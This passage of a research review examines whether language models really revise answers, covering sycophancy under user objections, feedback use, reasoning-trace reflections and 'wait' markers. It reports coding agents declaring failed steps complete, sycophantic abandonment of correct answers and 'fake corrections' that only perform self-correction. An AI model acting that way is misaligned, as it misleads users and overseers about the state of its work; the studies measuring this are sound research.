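| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models were more likely to abandon a right answer under pressure than to correct a wrong one when given a note with evidence. They corrected fewer answers when the same note was presented as the user's opinion, so they can't simply have been deferring to users.

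Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep right answers when challenged. On a fact-checking test, the trained model gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often when it received evidence.

A reference note may state the answer, so a model can correct itself just by reading it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used feedback that helps without revealing the answer. After each wrong answer, the model received one of three types of feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

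| Type of feedback | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Fixed message | "The answer is wrong!" |
| Self-generated | The same model, after seeing the right answer and any available solution | Which step is wrong and how to proceed |
| Strong-model | GPT-4.1 mini, with the same information | The same, from a more capable model |

More detailed feedback helped considerably. With feedback from a strong model, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, 26.7 points higher than with binary feedback. On a set of hard science questions, it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points higher than with binary feedback. Accuracy could not fall, because the model was asked to revise only wrong answers.

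Even so, every model stopped improving before it had fixed everything the feedback made fixable. The language model o4-mini classified the problems Claude 3.7 still had wrong after ten rounds. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to a failure to use clear, accurate feedback, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended reasoning. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The 100% figure is for AIME and covers few problems, because the test has only 30 and Claude had solved many of them.

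The problem is clearest on multiple-choice tasks. A program that never repeated a rejected option would answer a four-option question correctly within four attempts, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried raised accuracy but didn't close the gap. The researchers found no clear link between this resistance and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject, or the length of the reasoning required.

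Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed doubt about feedback quality by choosing requirements that a program can check completely. In one type of task, a text must have an exact number of words and contain certain phrases. After each draft, the program lists every violation, including how many words to add or delete. The researchers allowed 19 models up to eight revisions. The table shows how often the final text met every requirement for six of these models. "Placed words" tasks require certain words, often in certain positions, and "combined rules" tasks require a certain number of sentences along with other limits, such as forbidden words.

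| Model | Exact length | Placed words | Combined rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

These scores include texts that were right from the start, so the researchers also gave different models the same first drafts. When revising Qwen3 14B's drafts on exact-length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. The difference must come from how the models revise.

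When the program's request was anywhere between deleting 10 words and adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero. Failed runs also often reproduced an earlier draft exactly. Accurate feedback was not enough for many smaller models, while the two strongest models used it almost perfectly. But these tasks require no knowledge and no search for the error, so a high score doesn't show that a model would give up a mistaken belief.

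### When coding agents report success

A coding agent uses a language model to edit a program and run tests on it. The agent may report that the work is done without having fixed the program, just as a model may apologize without having corrected its answer.

In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents extended their own code over a series of steps, and separate checks determined whether each step succeeded. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. The table compares the failure rate of all steps with that of steps reported this way.

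| Agent's model | All steps that failed | Steps reported complete that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 65% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

A report of success is thus fairly informative when it comes from Claude Opus 5.5 but hardly informative when it comes from Grok 4.7. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages, the agents' own tests were not much more informative. The agent finished with its own tests passing in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

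Both benchmarks cover building software, so neither measures how often an agent wrongly tells a user that a reported bug is fixed. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) comes closer. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run but solved the problem in only 44%, although submitting a fix is not quite the same as saying that it works. Another test was the coding equivalent of a user's mistaken objection, because the researchers had already repaired the bug and the right response was to change nothing. All four models edited the correct code in most of their 50 runs.

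### Does seeing its earlier answer make a model keep it?

In a normal conversation, the model's first answer stays visible when it responds to an objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested what happens when that answer is hidden. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and made a final choice. In half of the conditions, the researchers replaced the first answer with "xx".

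Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Some difference is expected because a model that can't see its first answer may change it by chance. But the effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, with rates of 33.2% when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the conversation presented the answer as Gemma's own.

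*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Both results are consistent with the blind spot that Tsui measured. They don't show that hiding the answer or changing its attribution would improve accuracy, because a model that revises its answers more easily may also change more right answers to wrong ones.

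Kumaran and colleagues found an opposite bias as well: Gemma overreacted to contradiction. They compared its confidence with Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal adjustment for an adviser of known accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. Its confidence in B should become:

> (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should therefore keep B. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the ideal after opposing advice, but 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. In this example, a shift 2.58 times the ideal size would reduce confidence in B to about 0.37, and the model would switch. The two biases explain how the same model can hold to its answer too firmly in one conversation and give it up too easily in another.

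Showing the reasoning behind an earlier answer can also make a model less likely to abandon it when a user objects. Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier replies on the arithmetic task with their own text. When the text contained only the correct result, objections raised the rate at which Sonnet abandoned it by 17 to 32 points. With a full correct derivation, the increase was 4 to 6 points. A derivation with an error also made Sonnet somewhat less likely to change a wrong answer, though it still corrected the wrong answer far more often than it abandoned the correct one. When Huang and Zhang repeated the test on new problems, it was not clear that a correct derivation made Sonnet less likely to abandon its answer.

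### What a multi-turn benchmark must include

A benchmark must distinguish a model that checks its answer from one that follows a simple habit. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score if all of its first answers are right, as does a model that always agrees if the user always supplies the right answer. The test therefore needs both right and wrong first answers, and both good and bad objections. The cinema problem, whose answer is 42 dollars, shows the combinations.

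| First answer | User's objection | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | "I don't think that's right." | Keep 42 |
| 42 | "Children pay full price, so it's 60." | Keep 42 |
| 42 | "You didn't explain the children's price." | Keep 42 and explain it |
| 60 | "I don't think that's right." | Change to 42 |
| 60 | "Children pay half price." | Change to 42 |
| 60 | "No, it's 48." | Change to 42 |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) covers part of this range. Its simulated users argue for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when the model was wrong. This exposes both habits, but it can't show whether a model that moved to the right answer checked it or copied it from the user. The case in the last row of the table can distinguish checking from copying, because the user correctly rejects 60 but suggests another wrong answer.

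Each reply needs separate scores for the claim and the tone. The repair and damage rates cover the claim, and a label for apology or concession covers the tone. Reporting both together shows how often a model concedes but keeps its answer, or changes its answer without saying so. These results should also be separated by whether the first answer was right, since an apology followed by the same claim is harmless if the claim was right but misleading if it was wrong.

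The benchmark also needs a version of each conversation that leaves out the objection but gives the model the same amount of room to reason. Repeating the original question several times would show how firmly the model holds its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that an answer changes only if the user's influence outweighs the model's firmness, so the rate of changed answers alone can't separate the two. In Huang and Zhang's tests on moral judgments, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where the model's own answers varied than where they were always the same.

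Testing only one wording of the objection is not enough either. Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation between models' rankings when the user stated the opposite opinion and their rankings when the user only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 points when the user stated an opinion and by 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed the answer.

A benchmark needs questions hard enough that models get some of them wrong. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, each model answered 70 factual questions. At 96% accuracy, a model would give about three wrong answers, too few to estimate a repair rate. Researchers could plant wrong answers instead, but models correct planted errors much more easily than their own, so a benchmark should include both kinds of error and report them separately.

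## Does reconsidering inside a reasoning trace affect the answer?

Reconsidering does affect the answer, but less often than its frequency in traces suggests. Most reconsideration in a long trace ends with the answer the model already had. A small share corrects an error, and some replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An unchanged answer may still depend on the check that confirmed it, so researchers have both counted how often answers change and altered traces to see what the answer depends on.

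### How often the answer changes

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to go through each trace and mark every line that gave an answer or left only a trivial step to one. This model did not try to solve the problems itself. A program then compared these candidate answers with the answer key. Human raters checked 426 of the candidates and accepted 94%.

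Over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually less than 2% corrected one. The table compares the first candidate answer with the final answer for five of the models, averaged over the five tests. "Errors removed" is the net gain in correct answers as a share of wrong first candidates.

| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Errors removed, net | Tokens after first candidate |
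|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |

Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Their average token counts give a slightly lower range, 15.0% to 40.6%.

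The share of corrective reflections is a poor guide to how well a model repairs its errors, because it falls whenever the model repeats itself. On Math500, the easiest of the five tests, Magistral-Small produced an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace, or about 4,160 reflections over 500 problems. Its first candidate was wrong on 30 problems and its final answer on 15. Those 15 net repairs halved the number of errors, but could have come from as little as 0.4% of the reflections.

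Some of these repairs may not be real. The 30 wrong first candidates are 6% of the total, which is also the share of extracted candidates that the human raters rejected. If the extractor misread a correct first answer, the trace would appear to contain a correction.

In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them. They then ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate and had it give its final answer.

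| Test | First candidate right, as extracted | Right when stopped there | Right with the full trace | Tokens saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 36.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 28.4% |
| Math500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 49.4% |

Stopping the model at its first candidate answer lowered accuracy on every test, by 3.8 points on average, so the later text did affect the answers. When a second small model picked out problems that seemed to need more reflection and allowed up to three candidates on those, the loss shrank to 2.9 points, with 24.5% of the tokens saved. On Olympiad Bench, the apparent gain from reflection is 7.5 points measured from the extracted candidates, but 3.3 points measured from the stopped model. Either the detector often let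 the model run past its first candidate, or the extractor marked some right answers as wrong.

These counts also start only at the first candidate answer, which comes late in the trace. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 10,723 tokens before its first candidate and 3,676 after it. Any error it corrected in about the first three quarters of its reasoning therefore improves the accuracy of the "first try" and isn't counted as a revision. Most of the models also stated more candidates on Math500 than on the much harder AIME problems, so the counted reflections come disproportionately from problems with little to correct.

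### What an unchanged answer can hide

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and then checks each answer once. It never rejects a right answer, and it corrects half of the wrong ones. The checks leave 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones unchanged, so 90% of them are confirmatory. This is roughly the proportion that Kang and colleagues found, but here checking raises accuracy from 80% to 90%.

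The 90 unchanged answers are also more likely to be right than answers were before the check. The chance was 80% then, and it is now 80 in 90, or 89%. If a model wrote "let me double-check" but always repeated its answer, the chance would stay at 80%. When the answer is unchanged, the two kinds of trace look the same. They differ in how often the check changes a wrong answer, which can be measured only on traces where the initial answer was wrong.

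The evidence on such traces is fairly discouraging. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution in a trace with the alternative solutions that followed, leaving out cases where both were right. Of the remaining cases for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 5.4% went from wrong to right, 79.1% stayed wrong and 15.5% went from right to wrong. The later solutions therefore corrected about 6% of wrong first solutions. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered corrections in all ten combinations of model and test that the paper lists, but the share of right first solutions that were lost can't be calculated without the omitted cases.

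This conflicts with the results of Kang and colleagues, in which the same model's score on the same test rose by 2.9 points after its first candidate answer. The results may differ because a model can write a wrong alternative solution and still submit its original answer, which would count as damage only if one scores the alternative. Neither result establishes how often a second line of reasoning makes the model's final answer worse.

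In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) took an intermediate answer from Qwen3-8B's reasoning at a point where the model was confident and compared it with the final answer. When the two differed, they asked the model to choose between them. It chose the final answer at least 95% of the time, even with the labels removed and the order balanced.

Their figures also imply how often each answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the model chose correctly in 96.2% of cases where the final answer was right, in 6.7% of cases where the intermediate answer was right, and in 63.4% overall. These rates imply that the final answer was right in about 63% of the cases and the intermediate one in about 37%. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, the same calculation implies that the final answer was right in only 47% of cases. Changing the answer late in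 a trace therefore helped on MMLU-Pro but not on MuSR.

Shen and Yao also asked two models to answer without reasoning, and then let them reason in full. When the first answer was wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the test. A model can evidently reason at length towards an answer it would have given anyway, but in many cases the reasoning changed the answer.

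### Are there "aha" moments?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turned the "aha moment" into a definition that they could test. They saved versions of each model, called checkpoints, during reinforcement learning. A problem and a checkpoint together count as an "aha" moment if they meet three conditions:

1. Every earlier checkpoint nearly always failed on the problem.
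2. Earlier checkpoints rarely changed strategy on it in mid-trace.
3. At this checkpoint, traces that contain a change of strategy are right more often than traces in general.

With δ as the smallest gain that counts, the third condition is:

> P(right, given a change of strategy) − P(right) > δ

The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models and collected over a million traces on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a change of strategy, and a trace without a verbal cue such as "wait" automatically counted as having none. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (kappa 0.79).

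Changes of strategy occurred in 6.3% of all traces. The detector flagged only 1.8% of samples as full "aha" moments, and even that may be an overcount. The researchers drew eight traces per problem at each checkpoint and setting and accepted any gain above zero, so a single lucky trace could satisfy the third condition. But the first condition excludes ordinary repairs on problems the model could already sometimes solve, so the rarity of "aha" moments is not evidence that functional revision is rare.

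For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a change of strategy were right 2.57% of the time and other traces 16.44% of the time. Most of this gap comes from combining the tasks, because about 83% of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed strategy or not. The results for each task are more informative. The last column compares traces of the same problem and adjusts for how randomly the model chose its words.

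| Task | Traces with a change | Right without a change | Right with a change | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points (not significant) |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

The crossword result is unreliable, because another analysis of the same 83,200 traces gives a raw difference of −6.2 points instead of +10.5. The mathematics result is more reliable and also appeared in two larger models. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, at 20.4% with a change and 54.3% without, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how often its traces contained a change (4.96% and at most 0.25%).

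The adjusted difference still doesn't show that changing strategy lowered accuracy. A model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is going badly, including among attempts at the same problem. Traces with a change could then be less accurate even if every change improved the chance of a correct answer. The comparison is evidence against the claim that a "wait" followed by a new approach is a sign of success. Measuring the effect of reconsideration requires intervening in the trace.

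### Planting an error in the trace

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, used correct solutions that a model had written as the openings of new traces. They removed the sentences that announced the answer and, in one of two versions, also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Right after a correct opening | Right after an altered opening | Tokens written afterwards |
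|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 and 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 and 8,087 |

The models recovered from the altered openings and reached the right answer in 28.5% and 37.0% of cases, so some of the later reasoning affected the answer. But they failed to correct most of the errors, although the text contained everything needed to spot the mismatch. They also wrote nearly as much after a correct opening as after a faulty one, so the length of the reconsideration was a poor sign of whether the opening contained an error.

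Qwen3-8B also went wrong in 28.6% of the cases where its opening was correct. These were problems it sometimes failed, and "Alternatively" pushed it towards a different approach, so some of these errors may have come from prompting it to reconsider when it didn't need to.

The size of the effect depends on the planted error. Liao and colleagues later built a larger benchmark of questions with faulty first steps, on which the worst affected of eight models lost 11.4%. Testing two models on fewer than 40 problems each provides too little evidence to tell which figure is more typical.

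### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues extended this kind of tampering to every sentence of a trace. Their True-Thinking Score measures how much a step affects the model's confidence in the answer it gave at the end of the full trace. They cut the trace off after the step, add the words "The final result is" and measure the probability of that answer. Then they change the step's numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and measure again.

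A test that alters only the step being studied would underestimate the effect of checks. In the cinema problem, a trace might read: "The adults pay 24 and the children 18, so the total is 42. Let me check: 2 × 12 + 3 × 6 = 42." If someone changes the result of the check to 44, the model can still copy 42 from the sentence before. Zhao and colleagues therefore run a second test in which they also alter all the numbers in the earlier text, leaving the check as the only intact source of 42.

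> necessity = P(answer, given intact earlier text and original step) − P(answer, given intact earlier text and altered step)

> sufficiency = P(answer, given altered earlier text and original step) − P(answer, given altered earlier text and altered step)

> True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The vertical bars mean absolute value, so a step that misleads the model also counts as affecting it. Here are some invented values for the cinema check.

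| Earlier text | Confidence in 42, original check | Confidence in 42, altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 (necessity) |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 (sufficiency) |

The score is half of 0.51, or about 0.26. The check was unnecessary when the earlier text was sound, but the model used it when the earlier text was flawed. If the confidence in the second row had been 0.10 with either version of the check, the score would have been 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

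The paper gives real examples of verification that does and does not affect the answer. With the earlier numbers altered, one model follows its correct verification back to the right answer, while in another case the model ignores a correct verification and gives the wrong answer. In a third example, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute" it more accurately, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence in that verification scored below 0.005.

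The latest version of the study covers models from 2026. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations. Some were verification steps, but the scores don't show that self-checking is especially likely to be decorative.

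### Why a low score may only mean redundancy

The large share of calculations suggests that many low scores come from redundancy. If a model can get the answer directly from the question, it will stay confident however the text is altered, and all its steps will score close to zero. This also applies to the sufficiency test, because the question remains intact. A sufficiency of zero can mean that the model stayed right without the check, or that the altered text misled it so badly that the check made no difference. Only the second case is a failure to use the check, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

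Several steps can also support the same answer independently. If a trace reaches 42 in three independent ways, removing any one of them does not change the answer, though removing all three might. Altering the text before a step accounts for redundant steps that come earlier, but not for those that come later.

The timing of the measurement matters even more for revision markers. Because Zhao and colleagues ask for the answer directly after the step, the score misses the effect of anything the step would have led the model to write next. "Wait, is that right?" contains no information about the price of a cinema ticket, so it can help only by leading to a new calculation, and any benefit would count toward the calculation's score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal path.

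Removing many steps at once gives a better idea of how much the text matters as a whole. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and had it answer from the rest, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. The score therefore separates more useful from less useful text, whatever the reason for the difference.

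Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On MATH, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its average trace shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper gives the reduction as 66%, but that is the share that remained. On GSM8K, the traces shrank by a fifth and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The model could evidently do without much of its text on these fairly easy problems.

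Another experiment suggests that some ignored checks contained information the model could have used. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the model's activity while it processed a correct verification it had previously ignored. At the layer where this worked best, it recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases.

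That figure needs a baseline, because every case started with a wrong answer and any disturbance might change some answers. In a related test that also started with wrong answers, random shifts of the same size corrected the answer in 21% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. The chosen direction did better than the random ones each time, but sometimes only slightly.

### Do the words match what happens inside the model?

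Another approach is to read the model's internal activity as it writes, without changing the text. Boppana and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from this activity at any point in the trace. They also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, and they had another language model judge whether the text so far had revealed an answer.

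On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual exam questions, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the start of its reasoning, well before the text revealed it. When the model was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe immediately measured its confidence at over 90%, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and improved at about the same rate as the text revealed the answer. So the model seems to have worked towards its answer on hard questions, while on easy ones it wrote out reasoning after it had already settled on an answer.

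The researchers labelled each paragraph that contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. They compared two groups of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on the easier questions. In 215 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. In the rest, it was lower or changed.

| Turning point, per 1,000 paragraphs | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 |
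| Realisation | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 45 |

Turning points were a little over twice as common per paragraph in the less confident traces as in those where the model had apparently settled on its answer from the first paragraph. This is evidence against the view that models scatter such phrases at random, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" where internal confidence shifts a lot.

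The link is also less clear at close range. Boppana and colleagues tested whether turning points occurred within ten paragraphs of a 20-point change in the probe's confidence. For DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change, as if the change had already happened when the model wrote them. On the science questions this pattern disappeared. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the turning points tended to come first, which would fit the idea that writing the words helps cause the change. The results varied a lot with window size, so they don't firmly support either order.

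Individual traces can still look like real revision. In a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1's confidence reached about 90% for an answer that is right for Python 2. The trace then mentioned the version number, and the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer at around the same point. But the probe shows only that information about the answer is present, not that the sentence about the version caused the change.

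A lack of written reasoning also doesn't reliably show that a model did no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered reasoning problems without writing out their steps, sometimes as accurately as when they did.

### Deleting the markers

If revision markers help a model reach correct answers, preventing the model from writing them should lower its accuracy. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, using two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They set the probability of 30-odd words to zero, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" but also "I", "we" and "let". As a control, they blocked a similar number of randomly chosen ordinary words, such as "near" and "total". The table gives the models' accuracy on a single attempt.

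| Model and test | Nothing blocked | Markers blocked | Ordinary words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 28.0% | 28.5% | 25.7% |
| 1.5 billion, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| 7 billion, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 61.5% |
| 7 billion, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.0% |
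| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Blocking the markers raised accuracy in five of the eight rows. It lowered accuracy in the other three, all in mathematics, where rechecking a calculation is most useful. But blocking ordinary words lowered accuracy more in each of those three rows, so the drops may come from having to write around forbidden words rather than from losing the markers.

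The gains are also hard to interpret because the experiment cut every trace off at 4,096 tokens. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the same 7-billion-parameter model needed an average of 7,259 tokens to reach its first candidate answer on AIME 2024, and it got 52.1% of its final answers right, compared with 21.6% here. Under a tight limit, anything that shortens the reasoning can raise accuracy by letting the model finish. The word problems in GSM8K need far fewer tokens, and blocking the markers didn't help there.

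Blocking revision markers did not stop the model from checking its work. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to classify the replies and found that almost none of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective replies on GSM8K became unreflective when they blocked the markers. In one example, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and replaced 170 with 350. That sentence is also a revision marker, because it announces a reconsideration, but the experiment blocked only the most common markers and this was not one of them.

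In a softer version of the test, the researchers only asked the model to avoid the words and write formally. On GSM8K, this turned most of the reflective replies into unreflective ones, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points, compared with 1.7 points when they blocked the words outright. The loss was larger where the checking itself disappeared. However, the request also changed the whole style of the reply, and on some tests it made "wait" more frequent.

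Others have blocked markers to save computation. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) concludes that blocking words such as "wait" and "hmm" shortens traces without harming overall performance on problems with text, images and video. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to give the first word of a reflection a lower probability when the reflection affirms the earlier reasoning than when it does something else. So they blocked "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. This shortened the traces of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% at nearly the same accuracy.

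A model can affirm a wrong answer. In one trace that Liu and colleagues print, the model has to count the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. It multiplies 6 × 6 × 120, gets 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct." The right number is 2 × 6 × 120, or 1,440.

### Inserting them

Adding a marker can have a much larger effect than blocking one. Tsui's large gains from adding "Wait" are compatible with the small effects of blocking it, because Tsui added the word only after errors. A model that writes "wait" unprompted has usually reached an answer that it will go on to confirm. Blocking the word everywhere removes many checks that would not change the answer and a few that would, and the model can introduce the useful ones in other words.

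When some initial answers are right and others wrong, an inserted cue to reconsider raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each problem, then queried it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 answers, the second pass corrected 50,574 that had been wrong and changed 23,500 from right to wrong.

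By those counts, the cue repaired 23% of the wrong answers and damaged 23% of the right ones. Accuracy therefore rose only because the model started with about two wrong answers for every right one. At the same rates, the cue would lower the accuracy of any model that began above roughly 50%. On crosswords, the changes nearly cancelled out, with 5,380 answers repaired and 5,004 damaged, for a gain of less than half a point. The gains were larger for the answers the model had been most uncertain about, so it would make sense to use the cue selectively.

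The comparison is also between one pass and two, so it can't separate the effect of the word "wait" from the effect of letting the model reason longer. The researchers tried other wordings, but all of them asked the model to reconsider.

Jiang and colleagues inserted a prompt into Qwen3-8B's traces to signal an error in the first fifth of the reasoning, then sorted the model's responses into three kinds. One kind, the "fake correction", makes a surface edit to the text while the reasoning that follows still relies on the original mistake, so it is a clear case of performed self-correction.

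| Response to the prompt | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | 4.7% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| No correction | 0.5% | 31.1% |

The same kind of cue led mostly to real repairs early in the trace, but later it led mostly to repairs that fixed nothing. By then the error was further back and the model had built more reasoning on it, which could explain the decline in real repairs just as well as a change in the model's general tendency to revise.

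## Where do models learn to write "wait"?

Models seem to learn to write "wait" mostly from training text that already contains it. In the best-known account, the habit comes from reinforcement learning instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by zero-RL, which means applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, in this case DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the reply, not on how the model reasoned. During training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

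DeepSeek published an "aha moment" from partway through this training. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. The excerpt doesn't show a correction, though. The steps before the "wait" were right, the model begins to repeat them, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer.

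Word counts provide broader evidence. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The combined count of ten reflective words, including "but", "mistake" and "check", rose to five to seven times its starting level.

DeepSeek didn't adjust these counts for reply length. At step 8,200, it doubled the length limit, and the replies became much longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that R1-Zero's replies to competition mathematics problems were about eight times as long as the base model's. Longer replies alone could therefore explain the rise in the combined count of the ten words. They are a poorer explanation for the rise in "wait", which was almost absent at first.

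### Reflection before reinforcement learning

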